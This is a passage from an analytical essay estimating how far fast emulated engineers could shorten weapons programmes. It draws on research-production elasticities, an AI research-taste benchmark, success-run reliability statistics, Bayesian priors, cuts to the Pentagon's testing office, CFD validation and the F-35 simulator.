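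If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is above 1, a laboratory with enough thinkers can reach any output without running more experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed number of experiments limits output, however many thinkers the laboratory has.

Take an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, so that r is −1 and a is 0.5. The formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/E)

As the amount of thought, C, grows without limit, 0.5/C approaches zero. If the number of experiments stays at today's level, Y approaches 1/0.5, so output can at most double. A thousandfold increase in thought brings output to 99.9% of that limit. The formula is the same as Amdahl's for a project that spends half its time on physical steps.

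MacAskill and Moorhouse assume an elasticity of exactly 1. The formula then takes a simpler form that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

Y = C^a × E^(1 − a)

They set a to 0.7. A thousandfold rise in thought, with no extra experiments, then multiplies research input by 1,000^0.7, or about 126, and more thought would keep raising it without limit. The next table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity when the number of experiments stays fixed.

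| Elasticity | Weight of thought | Output with 10 times the thought | Output with 1,000 times the thought | Output with unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

The row for 0.83 corresponds to r = −0.2, a value used in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* With that value, the paper calculates that unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software about 30 times. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.83 thus raises the ceiling from 2 to roughly 30, so predicting the effect of fast emulations would require knowing the elasticity quite precisely.

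The 0.7 comes from American spending on research and development, about 70% of which goes on labour. The Cobb–Douglas form assumes an elasticity of 1, which makes an input's exponent equal to its share of spending, but the spending data do not show that the elasticity is 1. Some of the labour is also physical, such as the work of technicians who run the tests. If the exponent for a weapons programme were 0.4, a thousandfold rise in thought would multiply research input by 16 instead of 126.

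MacAskill and Moorhouse also account for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their full model, multiplying research input by 126 speeds up progress about 38 times at first, and less later as discoveries get harder. One mind running a thousand times faster would probably duplicate less work than a thousand separate researchers, which is an advantage of speed over copies.

In a footnote, they give a more pessimistic version, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Researchers first finish the work they can do in parallel, and then progress has to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. If progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort, ten million times the effort speeds it up about 13 times, and a thousand times the effort speeds it up about six times. This logarithmic form resembles a test-fix-test cycle more closely than the Cobb–Douglas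 form does.

### Opposite answers from the same data

To find out which elasticity is right, economists need a field where the supply of thought and experiments has changed a lot. AI research is a good candidate because its experiments run on computers and the price of computing has fallen quickly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes estimates of its staff, wages, computing power and the price of that power.

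The method is based on how companies respond when prices change. If computing becomes cheaper relative to wages and a company switches strongly towards computing, then computing and labour are easy to substitute for each other. If the company barely changes the mix, it probably needs both.

Whitfill and Wu counted experiments in two ways. When they counted the computing power available for research, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that thinking can easily replace experiments. They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because small experiments may not show what happens in big ones. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

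The answers differ because, relative to wages, a unit of computing became much cheaper while an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive, since those models grew so fast. Companies used far more computing per employee as the unit price fell, which looks like substitution. But they also spent a growing share of their money on computing even as experiments at the largest scale became more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

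We can't tell from the data which way of counting is better. None of the companies publishes how much computing it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that each company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. They acknowledge that this treats the number of large experiments as constant over time, which is a serious problem for an estimate that depends on how that number changed. Their checks mostly gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value slightly below 1 would imply a ceiling, although a very high one.

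In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings "inconclusive". They say it is still unclear whether researchers need more computing for experiments as models get bigger. They propose giving research groups random amounts of staff and computing and comparing their progress, similar to what Ho and Whitfill proposed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

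*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61 for how well one research task substitutes for another, such as coding for planning, but leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing for experiments holds research back.

A defence ministry could ask the managers' questions about its missile programmes, replacing computing with test flights. The answers might differ by stage. Early work on materials and small parts resembles research in which many cheap experiments are useful. Developing a complete missile is more like developing the largest AI models, because results from small versions may not hold at full size and each full-size test is expensive. The pessimistic estimate therefore seems to fit the later part of a weapons programme better, though it is too weak to support a particular number.

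### Choosing experiments better than the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how far good judgement can replace experiments. It used eight AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and predicting people's preferences. For each problem, an AI model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. The model had 40 hours on one graphics processor and could run one experiment at a time. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard for that problem.

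The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert standard. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain score, the model would typically need about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between problems.

The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration, and Opus 5.5 ended only 14% above the experts. The recent gains have come mainly from reaching a good result sooner, which is what a weapons programme with few test flights would want. Because the researchers ran one experiment at a time, the measure also suits tests that must be done in sequence.

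Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, compared with 49 for the best experts. These counts exaggerate the difference, because at least one similar model, Claude Fable 5.1, included several training runs in each experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

Emulations would have ordinary human judgement but much more time to think. Comparing AI models with people shows what better judgement can achieve, so a closer match to the emulations' case is the same model given different amounts of thinking. Claude Opus 5.0 was 0.58 times as efficient as the experts at its lowest thinking setting, 0.97 times at medium and 1.29 times at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking while its experiments ran, as a fast emulation could. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop an experiment early. Its efficiency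 rose by a further 38%, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true gain could be zero.

Thinking can also make an experiment unnecessary if it lets the researcher predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. They compared these predictions with the simple guess that each score would equal the previous one. Even the best possible prediction would be slightly wrong, because repeated runs of the same experiment give slightly different scores. Models have closed about half the gap between the simple guess and the best possible prediction, and they would close 90% of it by October 2030 if the present trend continues.

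Better planning had clear limits even here. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found no truly new component in any of them, or in the human experts' submissions. The problems also came with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

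### From graphics processors to missiles

The savings could be larger or smaller for flight tests than for the experiments in TasteVal, where a researcher could run dozens of experiments within 40 hours of computing and correct a bad idea the same day. A missile team may get only one or two flights a year, so each flight would justify a century of emulated thought. But because flights are so expensive, engineers already spend months preparing each one, whereas a researcher who can test an idea within hours has less reason to plan. Flight engineers may already have made the easiest savings.

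Noise is a bigger problem for hardware tests than for experiments run on a computer. The strongest human researchers in TasteVal began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each, which is cheap on a processor that rents for $2.50 an hour. Two missiles built from the same drawings contain different batches of material and fly in different weather. At $67 million per missile, a weapons program is unlikely to fly nine copies to measure how much those differences matter.

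Information theory gives the cost of this noise. Suppose that each flight in the example of 32 causes gives the wrong yes-or-no answer one time in five. A reliable yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, but an answer with this error rate carries less:

1 + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits

Finding the cause takes five bits of information, so the engineers would need at least 18 flights on average instead of five. If they first ruled out 24 causes on paper, they would still need about 11. Thinking can bring them closer to this minimum, but lowering it requires building better sensors or more consistent missiles.

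Engineers can also overlook the true cause of a failure. An emulated engineer could study the airflow around a missile for centuries without discovering a contaminated batch of coating, like the one on the Army and Navy's production line. A simple test might reveal the contamination in a day, so fast thinkers would probably want more cheap tests of parts and materials even as they flew fewer complete missiles.

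If the factor of 2.3 carried over to the fictional ten-year programme, building and testing prototypes would take about 15 months instead of 35. With thinking and decisions 100 times faster and materials work still taking ten months, the whole programme would take 26 months instead of 45.75, a speedup of 4.6 instead of 2.6. This estimate is generous, because building fewer prototypes doesn't shorten the time needed to build the first one. It also assumes that engineers fly every test to learn something. If the government requires a test as proof that the weapon works, they have to fly it even when they can predict the result.

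## How much proof a weapon needs before it is used

Engineers fly some tests to find out what is wrong with a design and others to show that troops can rely on the finished weapon. Better thinking can make many tests of the first kind unnecessary, but fewer of the second. A commander who doubts the engineers may not be reassured by a longer calculation, but probably will be by a run of successful flights.

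The Pentagon's developmental and operational tests roughly follow this division, and its live-fire tests check how well a weapon destroys targets and survives attack. According to GAO, initial operational tests have traditionally used weapons from the first small production batches, so these tests can't start until a factory is running. They also need a settled design. If emulated engineers improved a missile every week, successful tests of last month's version would be weaker evidence about the current one, and the programme might never collect enough successes.

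### Counting successes

Suppose that every copy of a missile works with the same probability R, its reliability, and that the flights do not affect one another. The chance that n flights in a row all succeed is R^n. Testers who want to show a reliability of at least R with confidence C must fly enough missiles that a worse one would pass by luck no more than 1 − C of the time. The smallest such number comes from setting the two equal:

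R^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(R) gives the number of successes, with no failures, that the testers need:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 90% reliability at 90% confidence, testers need 22 successes with no failures, because ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) is 21.9. Quality engineers call this the success run theorem, and Jose (2023) describes it as one of the most common ways to justify a sample size.

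| Reliability to show | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 |

The formula does not depend on thinking speed, so if the tests are the only evidence, a team of emulations running a million times faster than people still needs 22 successes.

Expensive programmes cannot afford nearly this many tests. At $67 million each, 22 of the Army and Navy's hypersonic missiles would cost about $1.5 billion. The production line can build at most seven a year, so it would need more than three years to make 22 and more than 30 years to make 230. The Air Force plans five flights of its hypersonic cruise missile. Even if all five succeeded, they would show, with 90% confidence, only that the missile works at least 63% of the time.

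A good weapon can also fail the demonstration. A missile that works 95% of the time has only a 32% chance of completing 22 flights without a failure. Testers call the risk of rejecting a good weapon the producer's risk, and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Allowing one failure lowers the producer's risk but raises the number of flights from 22 to 38.

Unlike the flights in a test-fix-test cycle, proof flights do not have to wait for each other's results. A country with 22 missiles and enough ranges could fly them all within weeks. Proof therefore depends mostly on throughput, and the robot factories that Forethought imagines would help with it more than with finding faults one after another.

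Weapons that must keep running for a long time are harder to test in parallel. The National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice* considers a requirement that the Army's Stryker armoured vehicle average 10,000 miles between failures. If failures happen at random, three vehicles that each drive 10,000 miles without a failure show this with 95% confidence. Thirty vehicles that each drive 1,000 miles without a failure would show the same in a tenth of the time. But if parts wear out, short drives miss those failures, so some vehicles have to drive the full distance.

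### Borrowing evidence

Engineers nearly always know something about a weapon before its proof tests, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge when they estimate its reliability. They start with a "prior", the probability of each possible reliability before the tests, and then update it with the results.

Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, explains a convenient way to do this, which treats earlier evidence as if it were a number of extra tests. Suppose that the engineers' earlier evidence is worth n₀ successful flights. After n real successes, the probability that the reliability exceeds R is:

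1 − R^(n₀ + n + 1)

The extra 1 comes from initially assuming that every reliability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the earlier evidence counts as 15 flights, six real successes are enough for a 90% probability that the missile is at least 90% reliable. In an example from DOT&E's official guidance, *Reliability Test Planning*, a vehicle may fail once during its test. Using earlier data shortens the test from 7,780 miles to 2,940 and cuts the producer's risk from 58% to 5%, while the consumer's risk stays at 10%.

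The extra evidence can come from several places:

- **Component tests.** If a missile has ten parts that must all work, and each works 99% of the time, the missile works about 90% of the time. Parts are cheap enough to test by the hundred.
- **Physical margins.** If a joint never carries more than 120 units of load in flight, and every sample breaks close to 200, then breaking ten joints tells engineers more than watching 22 of them survive.
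- **Earlier versions.** A proven missile with a new payload needs less proof than a new missile.
- **Simulation.** Computer models can predict how a weapon will behave in conditions that nobody has tested.

Fast emulations would be very good at collecting and analysing this evidence, so this is where they could reduce proof testing most. They might also recover evidence that programmes now waste. The National Academies panel notes that data from earlier systems can show how much more often a part fails in soldiers' hands than in developmental tests, but that programmes rarely keep such data in usable form.

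Earlier evidence reduces the number of tests more than it reduces their length. *Applying Bayesian Reliability Demonstration Testing to Downhole Electronics* (Shrivastava and Balasubramanian, 2025) describes a requirement that electronics survive 27 years in an oil well. Proving this by conventional testing would take more than 40 samples and over 15 months in a hot chamber. A good prior from earlier evidence lets engineers test fewer samples, but each sample still needs the full time in the chamber unless the engineers raise the temperature.

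Component tests can also miss faults that appear only when the parts work together. A missile undergoes vibration, heat and acceleration at the same time. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability* argues that a laboratory cannot practically reproduce this combination, so only flights of the complete missile can show how reliable it is.

### When the prior is wrong

In Bayesian reasoning, part of the proof comes from the prior instead of the tests. Suppose the earlier evidence about the missile was worth nothing, perhaps because the component tests left out a vibration that occurs in flight. Six successful flights alone give only 47% confidence that the missile is at least 90% reliable. A missile that works just 70% of the time would pass six flights about one time in eight, but 22 flights only about once in 2,600 attempts.

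A sensible prior allows for this kind of mistake. Suppose the engineers believe the missile is 98% reliable, but allow a 5% chance that they have overlooked a flaw that cuts its reliability to 60%. Six successes in six flights would reduce the probability of the flaw to about 0.3%, while a failure on the first flight would raise it to about half. A few flights are therefore likely to expose a serious flaw, though they can hardly distinguish 98% reliability from 93%. If the engineers had given the flaw zero probability, no test result could convince them it existed. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* warns against priors so strong that operational tests can teach testers almost nothing.

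A thousand emulated copies of one engineer could check a calculation and all miss the same error, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than the agreement of a thousand different people. Builders could reduce this risk by emulating many different engineers, and a government could reduce it by giving the checking to a rival team.

Who chooses the prior also matters. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) suggests using the maker's beliefs to decide how many items to test, because the maker bears the cost of a failed test. The customer can then judge the results with a "sceptical prior", which assumes the product is unlikely to meet its target.

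Shrivastava and Balasubramanian accept earlier data only if the technology is similar, the earlier tests were at least as harsh, and engineers expect the same kinds of failure. A modest improvement to an existing missile would meet these conditions much more easily than a new kind of weapon. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's scenario of decades of military progress in a few years, because earlier data would be least useful for the weapons that would give a country the largest lead.

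### A standard that somebody chooses

A government can use statistics to work out how much risk it runs, but it has to decide for itself how much to accept. DOT&E's guidance sets no default for either kind of risk and leaves the choice to each programme.

The most famous case of a government accepting very little proof is the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Nobody had tested that design at full scale. The Americans had tested their other design, a plutonium bomb, in New Mexico three weeks earlier. For the uranium bomb they relied on calculations and laboratory measurements, and a full test would have used up scarce uranium. The success-run formula gives zero confidence when there have been no full-scale tests, so the whole case rested on what the scientists already knew. The bomb worked, but one success doesn't show how large the risk of failure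 had been.

Other decisions fall between this and 22 clean flights. Arms Control Wonk (2008), an arms control blog, noted that Russia was about to introduce its RS-24 missile after three tests. Three successes alone would show with 90% confidence only that a missile works at least 46% of the time, so Russia must have relied on other evidence, including its experience with the older missile the RS-24 was based on. The blog also counts about nine American nuclear explosions for each type of warhead developed, which are too few to prove high reliability on their own. The laboratories now certify warheads without any explosions, largely by expert judgment.

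Governments also buy weapons that have missed official standards. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Cherry, Easterling and colleagues, 2015) reports that half of 52 major American systems missed their reliability thresholds between 2006 and 2011, and that all 52 went into full-rate production.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The United States has recently reduced its checks on whether weapons work, even in peacetime. Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, in 1983. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than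 $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cited sources who said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, had partly triggered the cuts.

The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had recovered to 45 by January 2026.

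GAO reviewed the effects in June 2026. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also feared that the armed services might use the Pentagon's rapid acquisition route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Ending a support contract had disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on the rapid acquisition route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

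The warning comes from people whose office had just lost most of its posts, so they had some reason to stress the danger, though they also knew the work best. Military Times points out that GAO described a risk but found no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Such a case would now be harder for outsiders to spot, because the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, according to a letter of complaint to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

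GAO's review assessed the office's ability to oversee tests but not whether weapons arrived sooner, so it can't show what the Pentagon gained from the cuts. The cuts affected cognitive work, such as reviewing test plans and analysing data. Emulations could do that work so quickly that a government would no longer have to choose between speed and independent review, though it would still have to decide how many test missiles to fly.

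### Hurry, surprise and combat

Hegseth has openly defended the general policy, saying that the Pentagon means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that falling behind China is now a greater danger than overspending or moving too fast. Thorough testing can also delay a weapon until the war it was needed for is over.

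How much proof a country needs depends on what it wants the weapon to do. A country under attack can make up for poor reliability by firing more missiles. If each missile works half the time and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four will work is 94%. An unproven weapon may also deter an enemy, because the enemy can't be sure it will fail.

A plan that has to work the first time needs far more proof. Suppose that a missile defence must stop 100 incoming missiles with one interceptor each. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, each interceptor must work 99.9% of the time, and showing that with 90% confidence would take almost 2,200 successful tests in a row. With two interceptors for each missile, 97% reliability would be enough, and 70 successful tests in a row would show it. But this assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they share a flaw, the second will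 probably fail when the first does. The same arithmetic applies to an attack meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear missiles before the enemy could reply, and a single surviving missile could destroy one of the attacker's cities.

The need for proof limits how useful a short lead is. A country whose emulations had designed a decisive weapon in months might not trust it enough to stake everything on a surprise attack. Hundreds of tests would take time and might reveal the weapon to the enemy.

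War provides proof much faster than peacetime testing does. An army that fires 20 missiles a day passes 22 launches on the second day, against real defences and with ordinary crews. Fast emulations could study each day's results overnight, much as drone makers in Ukraine already revise their designs using reports from the front. But this evidence is available only once the fighting has started, and soldiers suffer when the weapons fail. According to Warren's letter, the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam were among the scandals that led Congress to create the testing office.

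## How far simulation can replace live tests

A simulated flight doesn't need a missile, a test range or clear weather. If computers could predict real flights perfectly, emulated engineers could try thousands of versions of a missile and build only the best one. They could also skip many of the flights meant to prove that the design works. Engineers already use simulation in both ways. How much further emulated engineers could take it depends on where the simulation's errors come from, because they could correct some errors by thinking harder but would need measurements to correct others.

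### What a simulation is made of

Engineers use computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to predict how air flows around an aircraft or missile. In *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design*, Raj (2024) divides CFD into four parts: equations that describe how a fluid moves, a numerical model, an algorithm and a computer program. Computers can't solve the equations exactly for a real shape, so the numerical model divides the surrounding space into small cells and approximates the equations with arithmetic in each one. The algorithm sets out how to do the arithmetic, and the program carries it out. Engineers must also supply the vehicle's shape, its speed, the state of the air and any measured properties the calculation needs, such as how well a material conducts heat.

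A simulation's equations may leave something out, its cells may be too large, its program may contain a bug, or a measured property may come from a different batch of material. The simulated object may also differ from the real one. In *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications*, the Boeing engineer Edward Tinoco (2009) shows a wing whose simulated pressures disagreed with wind-tunnel measurements even when the lift matched. The simulated wing probably had the wrong twist.

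### Checking the program and checking the physics

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing its answers with measurements of the real thing, and a simulation that passes verification can still fail validation.

Suppose a program calculates a missile's drag, in fictional units, and the exact solution of its equations is 100. Each time the engineers halve the size of the cells, the numerical error falls to a quarter, but the computing rises 16-fold, because the three-dimensional grid has eight times as many cells and the program needs twice as many time steps. A wind tunnel measures the real drag as 108.

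| Cell size | Computing | Calculated drag | Error against the equations | Error against the wind tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 1 | 116 | +16 | +8 |
| 2 mm | 16 | 104 | +4 | −4 |
| 1 mm | 256 | 101 | +1 | −7 |
| 0.5 mm | 4,096 | 100.25 | +0.25 | −7.75 |

The program solves its equations almost perfectly in the last row, but the equations are wrong by about 7%, and more computing can't correct them. The 2 mm simulation is closer to the measurement only because two errors partly cancel, so an engineer who stopped at that resolution might trust the model too much.

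Measurements have errors as well. Tinoco points out that walls and supports disturb the air in a wind tunnel, and that nobody can directly measure the forces on an aircraft in flight. One Boeing team spent nearly a year trying to make its program agree with tunnel data on the position of a shock wave. The position was extremely sensitive to the wing's exact speed and angle, which made it a poor case for validation. Emulations running 1,000 times faster than people could have done the same work in about nine hours.

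Tinoco also argues that engineers have to validate the whole process, including the people who run it, and not just the program, because the answer depends on the cells and settings each user chooses. Emulations would have an unusual advantage here, since copies of one trained engineer would make the same choices every time.

### Beyond the measurements

Validation covers only the conditions in which somebody has compared the model with reality, and using the model anywhere else is extrapolation. Suppose a model of heating leaves out an effect that adds 1% to the heating at Mach 5 and grows with the sixth power of speed. Engineers whose measurements are accurate to 2% would not notice it at Mach 5, but at Mach 10 it would add 64%.

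Turbulence makes extrapolation especially risky. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and the smallest are tiny compared with the vehicle. They become smaller still, relative to the vehicle, as the Reynolds number rises. This number increases with the vehicle's size and speed and with the density of the air. By the standard estimate, the computing needed to follow every eddy grows with the cube of the Reynolds number. Tinoco's slides compare Reynolds numbers of 3 million and 40 million, roughly those of a small wind-tunnel model and a large aircraft. Following every eddy in the larger case would take about 2,400 times as much computing.

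Engineers therefore replace most or all of the eddies with simplified formulas adjusted to fit experiments. The formulas work well for smooth flow over a wing at cruising speed and much less well when the air separates from the surface. In *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016) wrote that even unlimited computing power would not solve all the problems of CFD, and they had little hope of a breakthrough in turbulence. They were too pessimistic about hardware, since they thought computers that perform a billion billion calculations a second were not close, and one was running by 2022. But in 2024 Raj still found the standard methods unreliable for flows that separate from the surface.

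In principle, a big enough computer could simulate every eddy without relying on approximate formulas for turbulence. It would still need accurate inputs, which are hard to get at hypersonic speeds. When smooth flow over a surface turns turbulent, the heating can rise several-fold. Where this happens depends on the roughness of the surface and on small disturbances in the air ahead, so even a perfect program could predict the wrong heating if it were given the wrong roughness. The heat shield may also wear away during the flight, which changes its shape and roughness. The air can become hot enough for its molecules to break apart and react with one another and with the surface, at rates that somebody has to measure or calculate. In very thin air the usual equations stop working, and engineers need different ones.

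### Boeing's wings

Simulation has replaced a lot of testing where engineers stayed close to familiar conditions. Tinoco and his colleague Doug Ball (2008), in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, both chart how many wings Boeing tested in wind tunnels for each new airliner. The count falls from 77 for the 767, around 1980, to 11 for the most recent designs. In Ball's version, the number of simulation runs rises 60-fold.

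Boeing's other accounts give different numbers, but all show a large fall. Boeing (2003) put the 767's total at more than 50 and expected to test no more than a dozen wings for the 7E7, later renamed the 787. Boeing (2004) mentioned "as many as 60" in the past. In the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009), Ball gives about 77 for the 767 but only seven for the 787 and the 747-8. The chart is probably the best guide, since two Boeing engineers used it and its figure for recent designs fits the forecasts of 2003 and 2004.

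But Ball also says total wind-tunnel testing fell by only about half. Each wing that reaches the tunnel is now tested far more. According to Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, this is partly because simulation is cheaper for a few conditions, but once a model is in the tunnel, measuring hundreds of conditions costs less than simulating them. They also say engineers have great confidence in simulations of a wing at cruising speed but much less when the flaps are out or the aircraft is near its limits.

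The speedup of a weapons programme depends heavily on which of Boeing's figures is the better guide. In the fictional ten-year programme with thinking and decisions 100 times faster, prototypes still take 35 months and materials still take ten. If better simulation halves the 35 months, the programme takes 28.25 months, a speedup of 4.2. If it cuts the 35 months sevenfold, as it cut the number of wings, the programme takes 15.75 months, a speedup of 7.6. Neither speedup is a forecast, because Boeing's engineers needed about 25 years to make these savings and today's missile designers already benefit from similar tools.

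Boeing's method also depended on old measurements. Tinoco calls validation a "never-ending" process that is difficult without a large collection of experimental data. With such data, simulation can predict results before a test. Before a 2006 workshop, several groups calculated how much a small fairing, fitted where a wing meets the body, would change an aircraft's drag. Their programs all counted as validated, but their results disagreed. The organisers then set aside the results that showed an implausibly large patch of separated air. The rest agreed better, and a NASA wind-tunnel test in October 2007 confirmed them. Emulations could do much more of this sorting of good simulations from bad ones, because it is cognitive work.

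### The F-35's virtual battlefield

The Pentagon built the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) because it could not stage the most important tests of the F-35 fighter in the open air. Pilots in networked simulators fly together against virtual enemies. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the scenarios included modern threats that American test ranges do not have. The programme needed 64 of these virtual missions to finish its operational tests: 11 defending against aircraft, 22 defending against cruise missiles and 31 attacking.

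The simulator was years late. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* gives its original date as 2017, and Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing* says the 64 missions were later scheduled to finish in September 2020. They finished on 21 September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, having once expected to do so in 2019. Defense One (2024) attributes the delay in testing to technical problems with the simulator and the pandemic.

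The last open-air trial, a missile shot, took place in June 2021, and the programme then waited more than two years for its simulator. The 64 missions flown in it took less than a month. The wait was for building the simulator and showing that it was accurate, and much of that work was software and analysis, which emulations could do very quickly. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, says that progress came after late 2022, when the test team joined the people validating the simulator and took over management of the project. AFOTEC had a hand in that change and may exaggerate its effect, but the account suggests that poor organisation caused some of the delay.

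Officials accepted the simulator on 1 September 2023 "with limitations" and with 65 known deficiencies, some in its model of the F-35 and others in its models of the battlefield and enemy weapons. DOT&E reviewed the plans for working around the deficiencies and judged the tests would be adequate. AFOTEC describes the simulator as a supplement to open-air testing, so the virtual missions completed the evidence from live flights rather than replacing it. By September 2023, the factory had already built 628 F-35s for the American armed services.

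Emulations could fix bugs in a simulation of the F-35, because engineers can fly a real one and compare the results. An enemy's newest missile is harder to simulate accurately, because the model depends on what intelligence agencies have learned and engineers can't test it against the real missile.

The simulator also has to be updated as the aircraft changes. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, part of the office's March 2026 report, engineers began installing a model of the F-35's newer software in August 2024. They planned to spend fiscal year 2026 validating it and to get formal approval early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, more than two years after installation started. DOT&E also objected that the aircraft's visibility to radar had not been measured in flight since the original operational tests. Stealth can deteriorate with use, so a simulator that relies on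 old measurements could overstate how stealthy an ageing fleet is.

### AI pilots in a real aircraft

An AI pilot can practise millions of dogfights in a simulator, but it also learns the simulator's errors. In 2020 an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in simulated dogfights run by DARPA. To test how well such training transfers to real flight, DARPA's researchers then put AI pilots trained in simulation in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board.

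The first flights, in December 2022, had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. According to DARPA, the team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In 2023 the aircraft also flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The changes average nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Emulated programmers could have written them in minutes, but would have needed flight data to know which lines were wrong. The 21 flights took about nine months, and much of the time between them probably went on work that emulations could speed up. The X-62A could also fly again after each test, whereas a team testing single-use missiles would use up a missile in every flight test.

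### Fast imitations of slow simulations

Emulations would also have to wait for simulations to run, and the two would compete for chips.

A surrogate model can remove most of this wait. This is an AI system that learns from measurements or the output of many simulations, then predicts the result of a new case without solving the equations. Generous and colleagues cite FourCastNet, an AI weather model whose developers report a 45,000-fold speedup over traditional simulation. At that rate, a three-day run would take about six seconds. Faster hardware alone, doubling in speed every 18 months, would not have provided this gain until 2045. Generous and colleagues treat weather as representative of the complicated simulations behind conventional and nuclear weapons, though they note that the speedup varies widely between applications.

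Weather is an unusually favourable case. Duraisamy, repeating a point by the engineer Karen Willcox, argues that AI forecasting was possible only because scientists had spent more than 50 years developing simulators and ways of combining them with data from huge numbers of sensors. Forecasters can also check their predictions all over the world the next day. Hypersonic missile engineers get far less feedback because they have so few test flights.

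A surrogate for a new missile would therefore have to learn mostly from simulations, and it would copy their errors. In the drag example, a perfect surrogate for the finest simulation would predict 100.25 almost instantly, but the wind tunnel would still measure 108. Training on measurements could correct the error, but only near the measured conditions. Duraisamy adds that AI learns best when success is clear and easy to check, and that even the goal is unclear in turbulence, his own field.

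Surrogates would still be very useful to emulations, which could use them to search a million shapes overnight, find the few with the most uncertain predictions, and choose the flight test that would settle the most questions. However, surrogates help much more with finding a design than with proving that it works.

### Digital twins

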